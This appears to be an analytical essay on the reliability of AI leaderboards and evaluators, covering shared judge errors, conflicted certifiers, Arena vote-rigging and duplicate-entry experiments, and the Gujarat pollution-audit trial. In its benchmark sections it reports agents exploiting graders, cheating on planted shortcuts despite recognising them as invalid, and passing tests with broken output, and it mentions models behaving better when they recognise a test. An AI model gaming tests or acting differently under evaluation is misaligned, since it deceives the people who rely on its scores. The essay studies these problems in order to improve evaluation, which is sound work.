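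Choosing judges from different companies makes a panel only slightly more independent. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between models from the same family was only 0.047 higher than between models from different families. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the average correlation in Kohli's panel also held for Artificial Analysis's three-judge panels, each of those panels would be worth about 1.7 independent judges.

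Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why more variety has a small effect. If two judges each accept a share *p* of false claims, the chance that both accept the same one is

p² + r × p(1−p)

If two judges each wrongly accept 20% of bad cases, both accept 9.8% of them when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, with one of their methods. Halving each judge's error rate would reduce shared errors much more than lowering the correlation does, from 9.8% to 4.2% with the correlation still at 0.36. But accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even among models from different companies, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

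Average correlation can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. On 5.2% of the problems, all 67 were wrong, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the result suggests that every model fails on a few problems for a common reason, which pairwise correlations don't fully capture.

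These shared mistakes can change a ranking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models were overrated because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct, while stronger models were underrated because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four older model families favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The choice of judges changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel balanced across families.

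Written marking criteria don't remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge, designed for marking against such criteria, and the two types agreed with each other more than with human markers. The experiment couldn't separate the possible causes, which included overly literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the humans.

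### Certifiers that depend on the firms they judge

Even independent and competent judges can give a misleading picture if the developer decides whom to ask and what to publish. Economists call choosing whom to ask "forum shopping". *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a product owner who chooses a certifier, which gives an opinion before users decide whether to adopt the product. A strict certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more people.

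Suppose a lenient certifier approves 95% of good products and 60% of bad ones, while a strict one approves 60% of good products and 5% of bad ones. If half of all products are good, approval from the lenient certifier raises the chance that a product is good from 50% to 61%, while approval from the strict one raises it to 92%. Readers can therefore learn little from an endorsement unless they know how often the endorser refuses to give one.

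Good products go to lenient certifiers too. Lerner and Tirole find that owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers, since users need less persuading. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found a matching pattern among real bodies that approve technical standards, where better standards went to bodies friendlier to the standards' sponsors.

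Shopping for approvals does more damage if the developer can hide rejections. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole describe conditions in which sellers first try a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then go to an easier one if they fail. Suppose five consultants would each wrongly approve an unsafe system 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that asked all five would have a 67% chance of getting at least one approval to publish. Independent errors make a panel more reliable if every verdict is public, but they make it easier for a developer that can hide rejections to get an approval it can publish.

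Payment adds another problem, which Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, analyse for the agencies that rate bonds. In their model, an agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish that rating, so the agency earns nothing from an honest bad one. A false good rating earns the fee, but if the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. An agency that has seen bad evidence will therefore inflate the rating if

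fee > e × p × R

Here *e* is the chance that its evidence is right, *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* is the value of the future business it would lose. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 10% of the time, and the future business is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $800,000, so lying is profitable when the fee is larger than that.

Reputation keeps the agency honest only if bad products fail often enough, buyers can trace the failure to a dishonest rating, and future business is worth much more than one client's fee. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, and admit that this is somewhat extreme. The first two conditions are harder to meet in AI safety. A system that an evaluator wrongly called safe might cause no visible harm for years, which makes *p* very small,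 and even after a disaster, buyers might not be able to tell whether the evaluator had lied or missed something.

The agency is also more tempted to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value, because those investors will pay more for an investment with an inflated rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more ratings inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer. A good record doesn't guarantee honest ratings either, since in a related model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, an agency can build a reputation by being honest and later exploit it by selling inflated ratings.

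Adding a second rating agency can make matters worse. Investors could learn more from two ratings than from one, but the issuer also has two chances to get a good rating and can withhold the worse one. For many parameter values in the model, investors and issuers together do better with a single agency.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating. That removes the reward for inflating ratings, but issuers could still hide bad ones, so the proposal also requires publishing every rating an issuer requests. Agencies sure of their fee might do careless work, so regulators would also have to oversee their methods. Arena earns revenue from firms it ranks, and under the publication rule it would have to release every private variant's score. Trials with paid auditors test such remedies more directly.

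### Telling a shared truth from a shared mistake

Judges also agree because they all recognize the right answer, and this must explain much of the agreement among good reviewers. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models could identify correct reasoning better than models trained specifically to check each step. Its whole panel was wrong in the same way on only six of 198 science problems, and only four of those were genuine shared mistakes. Agreement is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how the judges came to agree.

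Comparing separate groups of reviewers can reveal a cascade. If reviewers agree because they copied each other, each group will be nearly unanimous, but different groups will often reach opposite verdicts. If each reviewer's own evidence is right two times in three, two separate cascades would contradict each other 41% of the time. If all the reviewers could plainly see the answer, the groups would agree with each other, even with earlier verdicts hidden.

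This test can't detect an error that every group shares. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone can't reveal such an error either. If every judge scores long answers two points higher than short ones, the long answers may be two points better, or every judge may overrate length by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the panel.

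One way to find out why judges agree is to plant errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives judges deliberately corrupted factual claims and measures how often they miss the same corruption. If the judges agree because they recognize the truth, their approval should drop sharply when a true claim is made false. If they keep approving the false version together, they share a blind spot.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing any answers. They ask each judge separately about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. One claim must be false, so two judges that accept both have made the same mistake. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that a pair of models both accepted were false, and these contradictions were enough to prove an error in at least 11%. The method misses errors when judges accept only the false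 claim, because they don't contradict themselves.

Comparison with an outside standard also catches those errors if the standard doesn't share them. A stronger AI judge may well make the same errors. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two standards that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a judge from outside the panel.

The same reasoning applies when whole leaderboards agree. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a scale of model ability from benchmark results. That scale correlated at 0.93 with Epoch AI's index, which also combines benchmarks, and at 0.70 with models' standing on Arena. Part of the first correlation may come from overlapping tests. The weaker agreement with Arena may be better evidence of a real difference in ability, because Arena's voters are less likely to make the same mistakes as the benchmarks' answer keys.

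## Experiments that set out to move a ranking

Several teams have tried to raise a model's ranking without improving the model. One tried this on the live Arena site. Others used copies of Arena's voting records, or looked for ways to fool the programs that mark coding tests.

### Two copies of one model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena twice without telling the site that the entries were identical. The AI company Cohere, which made the model, employed most of the researchers. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Each version was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, so Cohere could reasonably have released either.

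| Entry | Score | Margin of error (up/down) | Models ranked between the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, one copy | 1,069 | 19/23 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copy | 1,052 | 21/22 | |
| Aya-Vision-32B, one version | 1,097 | 29/25 | 9 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, other version | 1,059 | 18/23 | |

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary statistical noise, because their margins of error overlap. It also complained that the researchers had left out the margins, which Arena had given them. The paper now includes the margins.

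Arena is right about the noise. If these are the usual 95% margins, each copy's score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. The trial therefore gives no reason to think Arena counts votes badly.

Models in this part of the table were less than four points apart on average, so ordinary noise was enough to separate two identical models by five places. A developer that had entered both copies could have published only the higher score, and many readers look at the rank and ignore the margin of error. The copies' margins overlapped, which is a good reason not to call either one better. Because identical models ended up five places apart, a gap of that size between other models is also weak evidence that one is better.

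For the larger model, the overlap is weaker evidence that the gap was luck. Two margins of error can overlap even when the gap is bigger than luck would usually produce, because luck rarely pushes one score far up and the other far down at the same time. The margins for the 32B versions overlap by only about 5 points, and two equally strong models would score 38 or more points apart only about 3% of the time. Arena's voters probably did prefer one version, and if so, much of the gain from choosing it would be real.

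Singh and colleagues used only two copies because they didn't want to take up more of the volunteers' time. One pair isn't enough to estimate the average gap, and it is weak evidence about the top of the table, where models often collect more votes and have narrower margins.

### Training on Arena's questions

Extra entries also bring a developer more data, because each model receives requests visitors type. Cohere's share of Arena's requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Old requests are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025.

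Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' respective training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics and code. Each copy answered 500 requests from ArenaHard, a benchmark that Arena's developers built from visitors' more difficult requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model.

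| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that training on Arena data mostly helps a model do well on Arena.

Arena objected that the result doesn't apply to Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and no human votes. The number of questions matters little here, because each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points and the rise was 26 points.

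The AI judge is a bigger problem, since GPT-4o may give higher scores to a style of answer that human voters care less about. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training which raises one score will raise the other by as much. If Arena's voters had made the same choices as GPT-4o, the third copy would have scored about 204 Arena points more than the first, but the real gain could be much smaller. A 204-point gain is almost as large as the gap between first place and the small IBM model in the November 2026 table.

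The trial also had no comparison group trained on the same amount of chat data from another source. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at open-ended conversation in general, which would make the model better for many users. MMLU can't rule this out, because it consists of multiple-choice questions.

### Adding votes

A developer could also have people or bots vote for its model. Suppose a model has 20,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and trails the leader by seven points, the gap between first and second place in November. Seven points are worth about one percentage point of win rate, so roughly 400 extra wins would close the gap.

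Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a dishonest voter must first work out which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, reports that simple software could identify the model about 95% of the time. The researchers then simulated an attack using records of about 1.7 million Arena votes. It took 696 dishonest votes to move the second-placed model to first place, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there.

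The attacker would need far more comparisons than votes, because the target model appeared in only about one comparison in 65. Moving the model from second place to first took about 45,000 comparisons, and moving it from fifth to first took about 206,000. The website's operators are much more likely to notice that much traffic than 696 votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could waste fewer comparisons by also rigging votes between other models. The Bradley-Terry model calculates all the scores together, so these votes can change the target's rank too. For example, if a rival's score depends partly on its wins over a third model, votes against that third model also lower the rival's score. In the paper's simulation, about 27,000 rigged votes raised a small Microsoft model by 15 places, while the same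 number of honest votes raised it by one. The targets were mostly small or old models well below the top, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could reach first place.

Both teams warned Arena in 2024, before publishing, and ran their simulations away from the live leaderboard. They discuss defences such as requiring voters to log in, limiting each account's activity, blocking bots and looking for unusual voting patterns. Arena already had some of these and was adding others. These defences make rigging more expensive but can't rule it out, because a rich attacker could hire real people to vote. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted the expected result. Against their more efficient rigging methods, even the strictest version of this filter left the target model six or seven places too high. The filter would also discard honest votes whenever a weaker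 model gave the better answer.

### Removing votes

A handful of votes can decide which model ranks first, even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model on top. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly.

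| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The two decisive Arena votes were losses by the second-placed model, an older version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An unexpected loss lowers a Bradley-Terry score more than an expected one. Without these two votes, the older version moved ahead of the newer GPT-4 into first place.

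MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it used 80 carefully written questions and expert voters. They may be right, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a short list is likely to have wider gaps between models. The basketball figure shows that a ranking can be this sensitive even when nobody doubts who won each game.

The search picks the most damaging votes to remove, so its result doesn't mean that first place changes whenever a few votes are missing. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that up to 30 random changes barely affected the order. When they chose the votes deliberately, reversing three or removing five was enough to change first place in the same Arena data.

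These counts depend on the method. For WebDev Arena, which compares models at building websites, Huang and colleagues needed to remove 18 of 10,501 votes and Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove 179. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set, so the true minimum could be lower.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of overtaking, in which the challenger's whole margin of error had to be above the other model's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, so readers who treat models with overlapping margins as tied are much harder to mislead than readers who look only at the order. Some rankings still changed under the stricter definition.

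Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out requests that don't distinguish good models from bad ones, and sending specialised questions to people who understand them. These changes would make each vote more informative, while security measures mainly keep out dishonest votes.

Retiring a model can also reorder the models that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, the first common early on and the second common later. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and didn't face D on the tasks where D was stronger, so B ranked higher than it did when all four models stayed to the end. The example was invented, so it shows how the distortion works but not how large it is on Arena.

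### Passing a test without doing the task

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. A program marks their work instead of voters, and an agent may be able to fool it. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) describes an agent that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built to do this. Tested on eight well-known benchmarks, the agent scored 100% on six, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task.

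In May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, an automated tool that looks for such weaknesses. The researchers ran it on ten benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine, again without doing the tasks. The tool reported 219 flaws, most of which came from a few basic design mistakes. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the marking program in the same place, and others accepted results that the agent could change or left the correct answers where the agent could find them.

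Wang and colleagues then had an AI coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original tricks, but when they ran BenchJack again, it often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four of the repaired benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real software problems, and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable.

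Repeated repairs worked better on four benchmarks with sounder designs. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any in WebArena or OSWorld. A different attacker might still succeed, since BenchJack and the repairing agent both ran on the same AI system, Claude Code. Wang and colleagues think a benchmark needs a new design if the agent being tested and the marking program share too much.

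A weakness in a benchmark affects scores only if models use it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and gave the tasks to seven leading agents. The agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, often with methods they had recognised as invalid. Telling them to produce valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Real tasks may offer fewer or less obvious shortcuts, so the 57.1% figure does not estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks.

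### False passes by real agents

An agent can also pass without solving the task if the tests check only part of what the task asked for. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) looked for such cases in 8,862 attempts at coding tasks by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models passed 4,487 of them.

For each pass, an AI auditor listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for anything the original tests seemed to miss. A new test counted against the model only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it, the model's solution failed it, and a second AI reviewer agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 1,545 of the passes (34.4%) were false, and removing them lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

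| Benchmark | Passes checked | False passes | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

Some false passes were cheating and others were mistakes. In one task, the tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another, and a model passed by cutting the end off the file, which made it unreadable. In another task, a model's code failed when used to reverse a list in place, a case the original tests left out.

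The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 false passes. On the other four benchmarks together, the rate was about 19%. Yao and colleagues rechecked only passes, so the corrected success rates still count any good solution that a faulty test rejected as a failure. The auditor was GPT-5.5, which may have missed mistakes that related models also tend to make.

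Lower scores don't necessarily change a ranking. If every model had the same share of false passes, the original scores would overstate what the models can do, but the order would stay the same.

Writing better tests in advance doesn't solve much of the problem. Yao and colleagues tried an existing method that strengthens a benchmark's tests without using any model's work, and it caught only 9.9% of the false passes on three of the benchmarks. A cheaper version of their own method, which audits a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest, caught 72.4% at about 15% of the cost. However, the full audit confirmed only about half of the cheaper version's rejections, so a benchmark that relied on it could fail many correct solutions.

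### Showing that a particular developer did it

In the Berkeley audit, BenchJack could exploit nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Yao and colleagues checked actual passes on the same benchmark by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that only 7.6% were false. Other models may behave differently, but a high score didn't necessarily come from cheating just because cheating was possible.

The Arena experiments prove that luck or a few hundred dishonest votes can move a model up the ranking, and they make it plausible that training on Arena's data can too. They don't prove that any particular developer's model rose in these ways. When the Google and university researchers published their simulations in January 2025, Arena said that it knew of no attempt to rig the leaderboard. That is only modestly reassuring, since a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter.

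Accusing a particular developer requires records of what that developer did, such as voting logs, the scores of its private variants or its training data. On agent benchmarks, the commands an agent ran can provide some of this evidence. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, used AI reviewers to read every run on its leaderboard and then checked each suspected exploit by hand. It counted a run as an exploit only if the agent's commands showed what the agent was trying to do, and it published the findings along with eleven borderline cases it had left out. Even a clear case shows only that the agent cheated, not that its developer knew about the cheating or wanted it.

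## Experiments on judges and auditors

Honest judges can distort a ranking if they see other people's choices before making their own. The best trials of this used songs and news items instead of AI models, but they are still useful here because one ran the same contest eight times, which nobody can do with a real product launch.

### Seeing earlier choices

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world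 started at zero.

A song's share of downloads varied more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so its success depended on more than the song itself. In every world, popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

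Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads, much as a leaderboard does. This comparison is less reliable because the share of female visitors rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second. Some visitors may also have clicked on the top song because it was easy to find.

The typical visitor listened to only one song, so the counts may have worked largely by influencing which songs people tried. AI leaderboards probably have a similar effect, since a buyer who tries only the top three models won't find out if the twentieth suits the job better. But buyers can check whether a model's code runs, and songs have no equivalent test, so herding should be weaker where people can test results for themselves.

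A single early vote can have a lasting effect on an item's rating. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen items on a social news site an early false upvote or downvote. The upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 10% of readers would normally vote for an item, about 13% would do so after the false upvote. Users tended to correct the false downvotes.

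If people who review AI models behave in the same way, a few favorable reviews on launch day would help a model more than a few unfavorable ones would hurt it. But professional reviewers may behave differently, because they have reputations to protect, whereas voting on a news site is quick and carries no risk for the voter. Neither trial applies directly to voting on Arena, where visitors don't see earlier votes.

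### Two committees, the same papers

Hiding earlier verdicts prevents herding, but separate panels can still disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured this disagreement twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first trial, in 2014, when the conference sent about 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two committees. The organisers divided the reviewers at random and the senior reviewers by hand, so that both committees had the expertise they needed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) compares the result with that of a repeat trial in 2021.

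| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | about 52% | about 51% |

Most papers are rejected, so two committees will often agree by chance. Disagreement on a quarter of papers therefore understates how inconsistent their decisions were, and the last row is more informative. If both committees had accepted the same share of papers, each would have rejected about half of those the other accepted. If they had decided at random, each would have rejected about three quarters.

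A favourable verdict from one expert panel is therefore fairly weak evidence that another panel would have agreed. Panels might agree more on whether an AI system has an obvious fault, because conference committees have the harder task of choosing among many papers of similar quality. Panels might agree less when predicting whether a system will be safe. The trials measure only how consistently committees judge and don't show which committee was right.

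### Knowing which model wrote the answer

A model's reputation can also influence a judge. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families, along with a web page introducing it. The page showed a model name, a release year and ability scores, two of which came from Arena's rankings. A third of the people saw an accurate page, a third saw a page for a better model, and a third saw one for a worse model.

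Before using the model, people who had read the flattering page rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who had read the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close, even though the first group used weaker models on average.

The quality of participants' work depended on the model's real ability, and the description had no clear effect on that quality. GPT-5 marked all the work. On a sample, it agreed only modestly with human markers, though about as well as they agreed with each other. Participants' opinions of the model changed according to whether it met their expectations, and the quality of their work didn't predict the change.

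Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards measure voters' expectations at least as much as the models. That conclusion is too strong for Arena, which hides model names until after the vote. The result matters more for customer surveys and endorsements, where people know which model they used. Everyone in the trial saw some model name, so the trial can't show how much hiding the name would help.

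There also seems to be no published trial testing whether seeing earlier ratings of AI output changes people's own ratings. The music and upvote trials are the closest evidence.

Researchers have tested AI judges with and without telling them which model wrote each answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own almost three positions higher.

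The researchers repeated the ranking on 200 questions with the names showing. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. The judges may have favoured a familiar style or kind of evidence. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the trial can't show whose rankings were more accurate.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored the resulting sets out of 7. Without labels, they showed no reliable preference for their own sets after the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness. But the same set scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled as another model's, regardless of who had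 made it. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own.

These results are compatible if AI judges respond to both style and labels. In the medical trial, the judges could already respond to an answer's style, so adding a name may have made little difference. In the story trial, the label was the only obvious clue.

The effect of a label can also vary between texts. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three recent models to mark four human-written texts out of 10, changing only the filename. Most labels moved the average mark by 0.2 points or less. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an exam answer 0.75 points more when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival. With the same change of filename, it gave part of a book 0.56 points less. An average across many texts can therefore hide a substantial bias on a single text.

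Some model names influence AI judges more than others. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the researchers changed the labels. Hiding names is an easy way to remove this kind of error, but it does little to reduce a judge's bias towards its own style, so a ranking should also exclude each judge's scores for its own model.

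### Auditors whose clients choose and pay them

Payment can bias a judge even if the judge has seen no names or earlier verdicts. The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India where highly polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules required qualified staff and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which created the same conflict of interest as in the credit-rating model.

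For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a new system in a trial of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed the new system and 240 kept the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool, which was enough to cover proper measurements. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These "back-checks" usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

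Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some plants still under the old system without warning the auditors, which gave them a ground truth for both groups.

The old system produced very unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Many auditors had probably invented their readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000.

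| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks found there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. When the researchers compared these firms' reports directly with back-checks, the improvement was somewhat smaller and could have been due to chance.

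### What each part of the reform contributed

Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, the trial is strong evidence that the package as a whole worked. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, so the higher pollution figures that auditors reported in the first year must have come from the other three parts together. The trial was too small to test each part separately.

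| Part of the package | Evidence about its separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None, because it always came with fixed fees and back-checks |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | None, although extra income alone can't explain why the same firms reported differently under the two systems |
| Back-checks | Tentative: audit firms with a recent back-check reported more accurately at plants under the old system |
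| Bonus for accuracy | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the bonus began |

The evidence on the bonus is weaker than what a randomized comparison would give, because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Anything else that changed for those auditors at the start of the second year could also have produced the effect.

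Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. An auditor could simply pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the work. Back-checks would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still attract clients. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. An AI regulator that copied only the central pool, for example, couldn't count on the same results.

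### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

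The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants cut the most. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at plants that faced a serious risk of punishment. An accurate report on an AI system may likewise change little if nobody will act on it.

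The regulator approved a permanent version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. The permanent version kept random assignment, a fixed fee and checks by academic auditors. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

The trial's lessons apply most strongly to AI where a second team can repeat a measurement. An AI evaluator's clients may also reward favourable reports, and a second team could rerun a sample of the evaluator's tests, much as the engineering colleges remeasured pollution. This would expose invented or careless results, but it wouldn't settle whether a system will cause a rare disaster.

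Auditors in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run more cleanly on the day. An AI model that recognises a test might similarly behave better during it, and a second test would reveal this only if the model didn't recognise that one as a test.

Gujarat's regulator also had more power than most organisations that might commission AI evaluations. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants in the trial submitted no report in a given year, some because they had closed or said the rules didn't apply to them.

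## Records of live leaderboards and three disputed scores

Nobody assigns models to a live leaderboard at random, so researchers have to work out from its records how the operator treated different developers. Singh and colleagues made the fullest attempt for Arena. They gathered about two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers, focusing on January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the data came from Arena's published voting records. The researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site themselves. Because unreleased models appear there under codenames, they asked the models who had made them and recorded the answers.

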